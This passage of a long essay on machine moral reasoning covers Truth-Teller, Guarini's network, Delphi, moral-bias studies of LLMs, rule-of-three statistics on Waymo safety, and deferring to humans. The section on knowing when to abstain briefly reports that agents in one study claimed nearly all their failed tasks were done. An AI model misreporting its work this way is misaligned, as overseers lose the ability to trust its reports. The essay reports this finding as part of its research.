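The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) traces the embedding method back to the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote that we know a word by the company it keeps. But "agreed" and "refused" appear near many of the same words, such as "patient", "surgeon" and "form". An embedding may therefore place two accounts of an operation close together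 even if the patient consented in only one of them.

Similarity scores are also easy to misread. When Kilov and colleagues compared language models' answers about moral cases that had little in common, the average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A score of 0.6 can mean that two texts are both about ethics and share nothing else of importance.

### Uncodifiability and particularism

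The trouble with consent might come from a fault in one small table, or it might be a sign that no table would work. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued more generally that no set of rules could capture a virtuous person's understanding of how to live. However carefully someone drafted the rules, applying them mechanically would eventually seem wrong in some case. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability of ethics. McDowell thought that a virtuous person is sensitive to what each situation requires, and that this sensitivity is more like perception than deduction.

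If McDowell is right, any list of features with fixed weights will fail somewhere, because such a list is a set of rules. But his claim is about rules that one person could write down and another could apply, so it doesn't follow that a machine must fail. A trained network runs mechanically, but nobody could read its millions of weights and use them as guidance.

Jonathan Dancy went further with moral particularism, which Howard and Muntean linked to their evolved networks. On this view, the force of any reason depends on its context. *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who promises to pick up a friend and then finds out that the friend is plotting a terrorist attack. The promise is then no longer a reason to go. A reason for an act can even become a reason against it. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure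 makes the torture worse. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021), which criticises Dancy, attributes to him the conclusion that a person who acts morally isn't a person who has moral principles.

Generalists, who think that ethics has principles, can reply that these examples refute only principles without exceptions. "Killing is wrong" might instead be a contributory standard, meaning that killing always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. When someone kills in self-defence, the killing still counts against the act, but the need to protect their own life may outweigh it.

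That reply doesn't quite fit the promise to the terrorist. If the danger merely outweighed the promise, the person who broke it might still owe the friend an apology, which seems absurd. A generalist has to add that some circumstances cancel a reason. The philosopher Marcello Guarini calls these disablers, and he also allows for amplifiers and attenuators, which strengthen or weaken a reason. Planning usually makes a killing worse, but in a just war careful planning may make it less bad because it keeps the killing within limits.

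A little notation shows how far apart the positions are. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the total case for an act be

$$T(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,x_i$$

On the simplest generalist view, each weight $w_i$ is constant. Guarini's weaker version lets a weight's size depend on the rest of the situation but keeps its direction fixed, except in a short list of circumstances that cancel it. Dancy holds that the direction can change too, and that nobody can list in advance the circumstances in which it does.

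A generalist can explain the hospital examples without adopting Dancy's view. A patient's refusal always counts against operating. It is decisive if he is able to decide, and it still had significant weight for Mr B, who was not able to. The crash victim hasn't refused anything. The torturer's pleasure is harder for a generalist to explain. She can say that only innocent pleasure counts in favour of an act, but then someone must decide which pleasures are innocent, which raises Kant's problem about applying rules again.

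Guarini thinks the dispute depends on whether the list of exceptions is "surveyable", meaning short enough for a person to use in reasoning. A program could apply a standard with 10,000 exceptions, more than a person could use, if it had some way to learn them. Learning would be impossible only if the exceptions had no pattern at all. In the abstract of a talk at IPM, an Iranian research institute, the speaker similarly argues that the more radical versions of particularism would prevent any kind of AI from learning to comply with morality, but that the weakest and most plausible version would not.

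### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

In the 1990s, two programs used a method from casuistry, the practice of settling moral problems by comparing them with clear cases. The medical ethicist Carson Strong had set out the steps. The reasoner identifies the relevant principles and duties, the possible actions, and the ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each action, she then finds a paradigm, a clear case in which that action would be justified. Finally, she asks which paradigm the present case most resembles.

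*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that makes the comparison in the last step. Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a few paragraphs on how they are alike and how they differ. It doesn't learn and has no training cases. A person describes each dilemma to it in a formal language, listing the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each. The program also has a catalogue of about 80 relationships and a hierarchy of reasons, with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top.

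In one comparison, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it. The situations share almost no surface features.

The program first matches the reasons in the two cases. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience and the other teams' right to a game played by the rules don't match exactly, but both come under fairness in the program's hierarchy of reasons. The program then compares how strong the matched reasons are. A client relies on his lawyer more than opposing teams rely on a coach, so fairness is a stronger reason for Victor than for the coach. One reason counts as stronger than another if the consequences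 are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none.

Lastly, the program chooses what to emphasise and writes the text. It argues that Victor has the stronger reason to tell the truth because his client trusts him, and then that Terry does because children will learn from his example and his motives are unselfish. It doesn't decide between them. When the second case is about Josh, whom a murderer asks for his next victim's address, the program instead reports that the cases are difficult to compare because a life is at stake in only one of them.

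McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade 20 of the program's texts, each about a randomly chosen pair of cases, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. They mixed in two texts by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, without telling the graders which were which. Out of ten, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, though two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three. With only two human texts, about different pairs of cases, the gap is at best a rough measure of how the program compares with people.

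Several ethicists complained that the program took every fact as fixed and never explored hypotheticals, whereas a person might wonder whether Terry's player had known his own age. They also questioned some of its more abstract matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same kind of benefit. Matches this abstract are easy to find and may mean little.

The program's successor, SIROCCO, dealt with the opposite problem, that principles are too abstract to match with facts. A code of engineering ethics may require engineers to protect the public without specifying which defects are serious enough to report. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, observed that experts link principles to particular facts when they explain their decisions. Over many decisions, these links define each principle by example. SIROCCO stored many decided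 cases with their links and, for a new case, retrieved the earlier cases and code provisions that might be relevant.

McLaren reports that SIROCCO predicted these better than both a version without the links and a program that searched the full text. The links apparently held information about relevance that the text did not. But experts had added this information case by case, and the user still had to make the decision.

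### Guarini's network for killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini tested the idea with a network that classifies short descriptions of killing or allowing to die. In each description, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one or more of eight consequences. The network processes the description one phrase at a time, keeps a running summary in 24 internal units, and outputs whether the act is permissible.

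Guarini trained a neural network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The network learned much faster when he also gave it the right answer for each incomplete description along the way, and some networks could not learn without this.

The most interesting cases came from a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may have an abortion after a rape, because in both cases another life was made dependent on someone by force. Guarini trained his network on the view Thomson opposed, that a person may allow someone to die to be free of an imposed burden but may not kill for it. The network classified all four training cases and all 33 test cases of each kind in line with that view.

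Nobody told the network which cases were alike. It nevertheless developed a map of them, because the values of the 24 units locate each case as a point in a space with 24 dimensions. Guarini measured distances on this map with Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely a group of cases is scattered. For a case $x$ and a group with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

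By this measure, a case of killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. Guarini suggests that this is how a person can reject an act and still be drawn to Thomson's comparison.

Guarini also thinks the map counts against Dancy's particularism. Killing moved cases towards the impermissible side and freedom from a burden moved them the other way, as contributory standards would. The network classified Jill killing Jack as impermissible when no motive or consequence was given. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless signal and kept the freedom from a burden, the network's output was "permissible". These regularities would be hard to explain if the two features counted only as an indivisible whole. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also doubts that Dancy's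 particularism can account for degrees of similarity.

The distance result is less secure than the regularities, because the measure can produce it without any moral insight. In a one-dimensional example, the permissible cases might average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the impermissible ones 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A case at 0.5 is then 0.5 from the impermissible average and 1.5 from the permissible one. Mahalanobis distance, which here divides each of these by the group's standard deviation, gives 2.5 and 1.5, so the case is now nearer to the permissible cases because they vary more. Guarini concedes that another measure might be better and says he knows of no research on which one people use for ethical cases.

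The vocabulary also limits the network, which can combine only the features that Guarini gave it. If the violinist's host had volunteered, most people would see the case differently, but the network could not treat it differently without a new phrase for volunteering.

### Delphi and its critics

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements by paid members of the public about everyday situations. Delphi accepted ordinary English, so nobody had to choose the features used to describe a situation.

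The best examples from Delphi are pairs of descriptions that differ by a word or two. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. The last two descriptions share six of their seven words, so they would count as near-duplicates on a measure of word overlap. Delphi also answered that throwing a metal ball is dangerous and that throwing a meatball is rude.

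Delphi gave the expected judgement on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen, against 60.2% for GPT-3, then the best-known language model. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers must teach models morality explicitly. Later general-purpose models do well on simple moral descriptions, so the comparison is now of historical interest. Delphi could also average 92.8% and still fail on the few examples where a small change, like the one in the bear example, alters the judgement.

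Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi was prone to pervasive biases and inconsistencies. The team put it online, where it received more than four million queries, and members of the public found many examples of both.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a more basic objection soon after Delphi's release and developed it in 2022. They argued that a model of what people tend to say about ethics does not establish what is ethical, though a system that answers "It's wrong" appears to do so. They wanted researchers to concentrate on how people already use language technology and who is accountable for those uses.

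Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, in that it predicts people's judgements. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed finding patterns in many people's moral opinions and later added principles of justice that could correct those opinions. Delphi attempts only to find the patterns. They also point out that AI systems were already making morally loaded decisions, such as screening job applications, without any moral training.

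The reply would be more convincing if Jiang and colleagues kept to it, but they call the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and Delphi's predictions "correct", as if Delphi were a pupil learning the subject rather than a survey of opinion. Even so, if the test is whether a program can notice that a small change matters to people, the bear examples count as successes even if the majority is wrong about bears.

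### Yes, no and the wish to do nothing

More recent studies test general-purpose language models, often by changing a detail that should not affect the answer. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting.

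A second study, with 490 people, repeated this result and found another bias. Unlike people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite course. For example, a model might recommend reporting in 30% of its answers to "Should I report my colleague?" and 50% of its answers to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" The 20-point difference comes from wording alone. The average, 40%, is a better estimate of how often the model recommends reporting, though it can't show whether any tendency against reporting is a bias or a reasonable view about colleagues.

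PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted with more natural dilemmas, while the human participants showed neither. 404 Media reports that the biases may arise when companies train a model to behave like a good chatbot. If so, people's ratings of the models' answers helped create biases that the study's participants did not show.

These models are now old, but wording still affected some of their successors. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered everyday conflicts taken from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable under superficial edits but highly sensitive to the point of view from which the story was told. The instructions and the required answer format also affected whether a model blamed the narrator.

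Changing a story's point of view is a less clear test than changing the form of the answer ("yes" or "no"). A sensible reader may trust a story less when the person telling it benefits from it, so some change in the verdict could be reasonable. A change in the verdict due to the form of the answer is harder to justify, because the form gives no information about who behaved badly.

### A test with a thousand noisy cases

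Kilov and colleagues are more optimistic. They asked language models to list the morally relevant features of each case, rather than give verdicts, and checked whether irrelevant material changed the list. This method needs no answer key and avoids using one language model to mark another, which they compare to students marking each other's homework.

The test used 1,000 short cases, written by GPT-5.4, about personal, professional and social life and the treatment of outsiders. Noise was added in three ways: a short emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated conversation with a chatbot. The stories were positive, neutral or negative, which made five conditions in all. Two experts checked 30 of the cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. The test covered eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and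 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The noise often changed how many features a model listed. To see whether it also changed the content of the lists, the researchers matched each feature on one list with its closest counterpart on the other and averaged the cosine similarities. The averages ran from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. A very small model from 2024 did much worse and sometimes scored no higher than it would have for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

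But it would barely detect the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of the refused amputation, and the noise makes it forget the refusal. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the refusal has no better counterpart than an unrelated feature, at about 0.6, the average is

$$\frac{9\times0.86+0.60}{10}=0.834$$

That is a drop of less than 0.03, about the size of the ordinary variation between cases, so a model could lose the one deciding feature and still pass easily.

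The choice of cases made the task easier too. Kilov and colleagues scored each text with a dictionary of morally loaded words, rejected those that scored too low, and favoured the highest-scoring ones. The wording of such texts makes it easier to identify what matters. On a hospital ward, the decisive fact may be that a form is still unsigned, which can be stated without any morally loaded words.

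The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they concern different steps. A model may list the patient's refusal every time and still give a verdict that depends on the question's wording. The list may be more useful than the verdict to a system that retrieves cases, since the system could search for other cases involving a refusal, but the verdict matters more to a patient who acts on the advice.

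All these tests share a gap, which Kilov and colleagues acknowledge in their own. A model that gave the same generic list for every case would be perfectly stable but have no moral sensitivity. A model has to ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. The hospital could test for both by rewriting the amputation case in 50 ways that keep the patient's refusal, then writing 50 more versions that keep the original wording except that the patient agrees. A model that always answers "don't operate" would get the first 50 right and the second 50 wrong. One that relied on the wording would do badly on both sets.

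Even a program that got full marks would have compared only situations that somebody had already put into words. The person who writes the description of a patient decides whether to mention that the patient turned away when the surgeon came in. If the writer leaves that out, a program that reads the description can't include it in the comparison.

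## Situations too rare or too costly to learn by trial

A program that compares new situations with recorded ones may have almost no records to draw on for the gravest decisions. A hospital can't let it try several responses to a torn aorta and keep whichever works best, because the mistakes that would teach it most would harm patients. Torn aortas are also rare, so the program would have few cases to learn from.

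A disaster can also end the learning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless-car programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A developer may therefore stop hoping to learn from disasters and try only to show that they are rare enough, which raises the question of how much a clean record proves.

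### The rule of three

Suppose a program has handled $n$ situations without a failure, and that each carried the same independent chance $p$ of one. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

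Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could plausibly be when no failures have been observed. After 300 situations without a failure, the true rate is probably below 1%. It may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

To show with 95% confidence that a triage program misses fewer than one torn aorta in 100, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 torn aortas without a miss. If one patient in 1,000 has the condition, the hospital would have to see about 300,000 patients to find that many. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate after $n$ cases from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the hospital would then need about 474 cases.

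In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

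Proving more ambitious claims takes far more driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Researchers would have to record 96 deaths to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common, and 3.9 million miles without one would show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

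### What 271 million driverless miles settle

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is within 2% of Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their test also requires a record without deaths, whoever was at fault, and Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports a fatal crash. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

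The national death rate is also the wrong comparison for a taxi service on city streets. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | yes |
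| Crashes with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | yes |
| Intersection crashes with an airbag deployment | 12 | 241 | yes |
| Rear-end crashes with an airbag deployment | 34 | 57 | yes |
| Head-on crashes with an airbag deployment | 9 | 13 | no |
| Deaths alone | not reported separately | not reported separately | too few miles |

*Waymo's figures to June 2026. The first two rows are calculated from the reductions it gives and are approximate.*

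These are the company's own figures, but Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar result by another method. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and picked out the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, against 82% in Waymo's figures. The agreement is reassuring because the two human benchmarks are very different. IIHS used 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo used 3.77, which includes an estimate of crashes that people never report.

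The IIHS study found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. The evidence on cyclists was almost as uncertain, because the three crashes with them were compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human one. Waymo's larger record now includes nine crashes that injured cyclists, while Waymo would expect 65 from human drivers, so more driving did eventually show a lower rate.

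Part of the reduction in injuries occurs because many driverless cars have no one in them. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the more serious crashes of several driverless fleets with those of human drivers, and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have also fallen by 82%.

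Other fleets may crash more or less often than Waymo's. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. A lower crash rate than that of human drivers also doesn't make a car safe in every sense, because the human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

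Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, before any of this evidence was available. Its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year. Even if nothing had gone wrong in those miles, by the rule of three the death rate could still have been more than 3,000 times that of human drivers, so anyone who judged the cars ready had to rely on something other than their driverless record.

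### Simulated and generated situations

A program can fail any number of times in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran its own program in place of one of the drivers. The program avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This test covers situations in which people failed, but a program may fail in others. Most drivers know to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, so few such encounters appear in records of fatal crashes. Yet The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. One car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

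A little arithmetic shows how much such gaps can matter. If $u$ is the share of real situations that the simulator leaves out, the overall failure rate is

$$F=(1-u)\,a+u\,b$$

where $a$ is the failure rate in situations like the simulated ones and $b$ is the rate in the rest. A million simulated runs without a failure suggest that $a$ is at most about three in a million. But if the simulator leaves out one situation in 1,000 and the program fails in a tenth of those, they add 100 failures per million. Another billion runs in the same simulator would leave that number unchanged.

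The rules of the board game Go define everything that can happen in a game, so a simulator of Go leaves nothing out. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, soon far surpassed human players. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, takes this as a sign of what such learning could do for weapons. But a simulator for weapons would be less complete, because a simulated block of flats, for example, contains only the residents that a programmer put there.

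Designers can widen a simulator's range by generating variants of recorded situations, much as Feng and colleagues did with legal questions. They might move a pedestrian, darken the street or add a parked van. This works if the missing situations are new combinations of features that the designers already describe. A generator that varied only a patient's vital signs and pain could produce thousands of cases of torn aortas, but never one in which heart drugs hid a racing pulse, because its descriptions don't include drugs. If a program fails in two of 1,000 generated variants, that rate is also little guide to how often it will fail on the road until someone estimates how common those variants are.

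### Near misses and other people's cases

Minor incidents are far more common than disasters, so a program could learn from them much sooner. In 41% of the vehicle and object collisions that Waymo had to report, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

Learning about disasters from minor incidents, however, requires assuming that both have the same causes, and often they don't. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 83% of the head-on crashes in their sample to the police, but only 7% of those in which a car was reversing. A program that learned equally from every collision would become very good at avoiding minor ones, such as those that happen while reversing, but not necessarily serious ones.

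The near misses most worth recording are those that a small change would have made fatal. The student crossing in Austin is one, because the car had already made a decision that could have killed a child. But someone has to recognise such an event as a near miss, because a store that recorded only collisions would omit it.

Learners can also pool their cases. If 100 hospitals shared their records, they would collect 300 cases of torn aorta 100 times as fast as one hospital. People share experience through case reports and textbooks. A fleet of self-driving cars can share it more completely, because an update changes all of them. But the cars also share their faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because of their behavior around school buses.

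Records of other people's decisions help a learner only if it tends to go wrong in the same situations as those people did. Jang found that the share of crashes involving a single vehicle was only 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share for driverless cars. A language model sorted the crash reports into types, and its errors could explain more of the second finding than of the first. Records of human crashes would therefore include many mistakes that a driverless car rarely makes and omit some that are typical of it. Gaps in people's decisions can also leave gaps in the records, as happened with the New York bail records.

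### When to ask a person

If a program can't learn enough about a kind of situation, it could leave that kind to people. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when this pays, first in the 1950s and more fully in 1970, for machines that read printed characters. In the simplest version every mistake costs 1 and asking a person costs $c$. The program should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than $c$:

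$$1-\max_y \Pr(y\mid s)>c$$

Here $y$ ranges over the possible right answers for situation $s$.

At the front desk some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that leaving an emergency in the waiting room costs 1,000, an unnecessary consultation costs 5, and asking a senior nurse costs 1. If $p$ is the probability that the patient needs a doctor at once, the expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
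|---|---|---|
| Wait | $1000p$ | $p$ is below 0.001 |
| Ask the nurse | 1 | $p$ is between 0.001 and 0.8 |
| See a doctor at once | $5(1-p)$ | $p$ is above 0.8 |

*An invented example of Chow's rule with unequal costs.*

The program should ask a person about a patient who has only a 1% chance of being an emergency. A designer who counted all mistakes equally would let it decide that case alone, since the chance of a mistake is only 1%. As with the rules for keeping cases, the threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which a person has to decide.

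The calculation assumes that the nurse is always right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, dropped that assumption. Their method trains the program's decisions together with a second function that chooses who decides, using records of what the expert did in each training case. If $h(s)$ is the program's decision, $m$ the expert's and $y$ the right one, and $r(s)=1$ means that the program hands the case over, then the aim is to minimise the combined error

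$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(s)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(s)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(s)=1]\big]$$

The program should then hand a case to the expert only when the expert is more likely to be right about it. If the program judges 70% of feverish newborns correctly and the nurse 60%, the program should keep those cases, even when its confidence is low.

This is an improvement wherever there are enough cases to compare the two. If the nurse has seen a condition only once, her measured accuracy for it is either 0% or 100%, and neither figure is a reliable measure of her skill. The best person to ask about a torn aorta may be a surgeon who never appears in the hospital's triage records.

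Handing a decision to a person also has risks. IIHS notes that people who supervise a partly automated car can lose concentration because the work is monotonous, and someone whom a program consults twice a year may be badly out of practice. On the road, waiting for an answer can be dangerous too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or deploy an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when Waymo's cars were at fault, they had almost always been too cautious. One had stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

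### Whether a program knows that it is out of its depth

Chow's rule depends on the accuracy of the probability it is given. The man with the torn aorta had normal vital signs, and his nearest neighbours in the hospital's records were patients with sore throats. From those neighbours the program might put $p$ at 0.0005 and tell him to wait without asking anyone. The program cannot judge his case reliably, but $p$ is its only measure of doubt, and a value that low marks the case as easy.

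The hospital could check such estimates against what happened. To confirm that fewer than one in 1,000 of the patients whom the program confidently leaves waiting are emergencies, the hospital would have to follow up 3,000 of them and find no emergencies. It could do this for confident decisions as a whole but not separately for every rare disease, so the program's confidence can be accurate on average and badly wrong for one kind of patient.

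Language models have also had trouble recognising when they should not answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models questions they ought to decline, such as those that rest on a false premise or omit essential information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average. Newer models may have improved. Outdated experience made the agents that Xu and colleagues tested similarly overconfident, and they reported nearly all their failed tasks as done.

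Waymo's cars can contact a person for more information in difficult or unusual situations, which the company says is part of the reason it could expand safely. Their behaviour near school buses suggests that recognising an unusual situation is not enough. The regulator described a defect in which cars could pass a bus after initially slowing or stopping for it, so they had evidently responded to something about the bus.

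### Learning after approval

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the trials. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies the reliability of computer systems, made this point about the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Their inference assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. If a program changes itself after every situation, each failure-free trial is, strictly speaking, evidence about an earlier version of the program.

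Most updates change little, so evidence from earlier versions keeps some of its value. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, as car-safety researchers commonly do, because each version alone would have too few. But a pooled record is weak evidence of what the latest change did in a rare situation. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars' behaviour around school buses in November 2025. A year later the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after that date. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The strength of that evidence depends on how many stopped school buses the cars met in those months. Showing that the violation rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation.

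Regulators could avoid the problem by freezing every program at approval, but the hospital's program would then keep telling patients with sore throats to wait during a diphtheria outbreak, because that advice was right at approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted a compromise for medical devices that use AI. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, allows for changes made automatically by the software as well as those made by people.

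For the front desk, such a plan might allow the program to retrain every three months on recent patients. Before each release, the hospital would test the new version on a fixed set of past cases, including every torn aorta on record, and keep the old version if the new one missed any of them. The program would keep learning, but the hospital would use only tested versions with patients. The weakness is that the plan covers only the changes and dangers that someone foresaw, and a test set drawn up before the outbreak would contain no cases of diphtheria.

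Weapons raise the same question with higher stakes. Hua explains that reinforcement learning can merge training with use, so that a weapon would try different actions in the field and adjust itself according to the results. This would help it adapt to uncertain surroundings, but it would also make its behaviour hard to predict or explain. Many lawyers conclude that people could not meaningfully control such a weapon and that the law of war should therefore forbid it.

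Hua disagrees. She thinks a learning weapon might one day spare more civilians than a human commander would, and that a blanket requirement for a person to approve every attack could prevent this. She endorses Alan Schuller's proposed standard, that the weapon's compliance with the law must be reasonably predictable, and would also require its designers to make compliance as predictable as they can.

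Her argument is strongest against the idea that more human control always means fewer deaths, which is an empirical claim and may be false. But her standard still requires evidence that the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and each time a weapon retrains itself between attacks, its earlier tests become weaker evidence. A weapon that learned only between missions, with each new version tested before use, would meet the standard more easily. Even then, the testers would need a set of attacks with agreed verdicts, and the verdicts on proportionality would be their own judgements.

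## Whether learned experience can be practical wisdom

If a weapon's testers have to supply the verdicts on proportionality, the weapon depends on their practical wisdom. It could do without theirs only if it had learned practical wisdom itself. Some philosophers who doubt that this is possible deny that a machine could decide well when no rule settles the matter. Others accept that it might, but deny that it would be virtuous or that anyone could hold it responsible. It matters which of these denials an argument supports, because a hospital might be content with a program that decided well but had no virtue, as long as a doctor answered for the decisions.

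### Moral knowledge as a trained skill

In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, the philosopher Churchland (1998) compared moral learning with the training of a neural network. His account suggests an argument that machines could have moral knowledge:

1. Moral knowledge is a set of skills in recognising social situations and responding to them.
2. A brain holds such skills in the strengths of the connections between its neurons, and acquires them by adjusting those strengths after failures.
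3. An artificial neural network can acquire skills in broadly the same way.
4. So an artificial network could acquire moral knowledge.

Churchland was writing about human morality and thought artificial learning a poor imitation of what happens in brains, so the conclusion goes further than his. His model was a network that learns to tell faces from other objects, then men's faces from women's, and finally one named person from another. Each category has a typical example, or prototype, at its centre. He suggested that moral training likewise teaches people to tell actions that matter morally from those that don't, then bad actions from praiseworthy ones, then lying from cheating. A situation is ambiguous if it resembles two prototypes. For example, someone who hears a trivial but hurtful remark about a friend may see telling the friend as honest or as cruel. In a moral argument, each side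 points out features of the situation that might lead the other to match it to a different prototype.

Churchland's later paper *Rules* adds that it is very hard to write down rules that would turn a reader into a pianist or a chess master. It also argues that no living creature could search all its moral rules for the relevant ones in time to act.

Churchland's account explains how a system could hold moral knowledge without consulting rules, but not what makes the knowledge it learns moral. In an artificial network, a separate "teacher" program measures the failures, and a network with a bad teacher learns bad categories just as easily. Churchland's list of social skills includes negotiating with people and manipulating them, and a con artist may excel at both. He also warned that a skewed set of examples produces distorted categories, and he left moral theory to moral thinkers. His account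 therefore supports the claim that a machine could learn to decide well from good verdicts, but leaves open whether the machine would be virtuous.

### Learning from an exemplar

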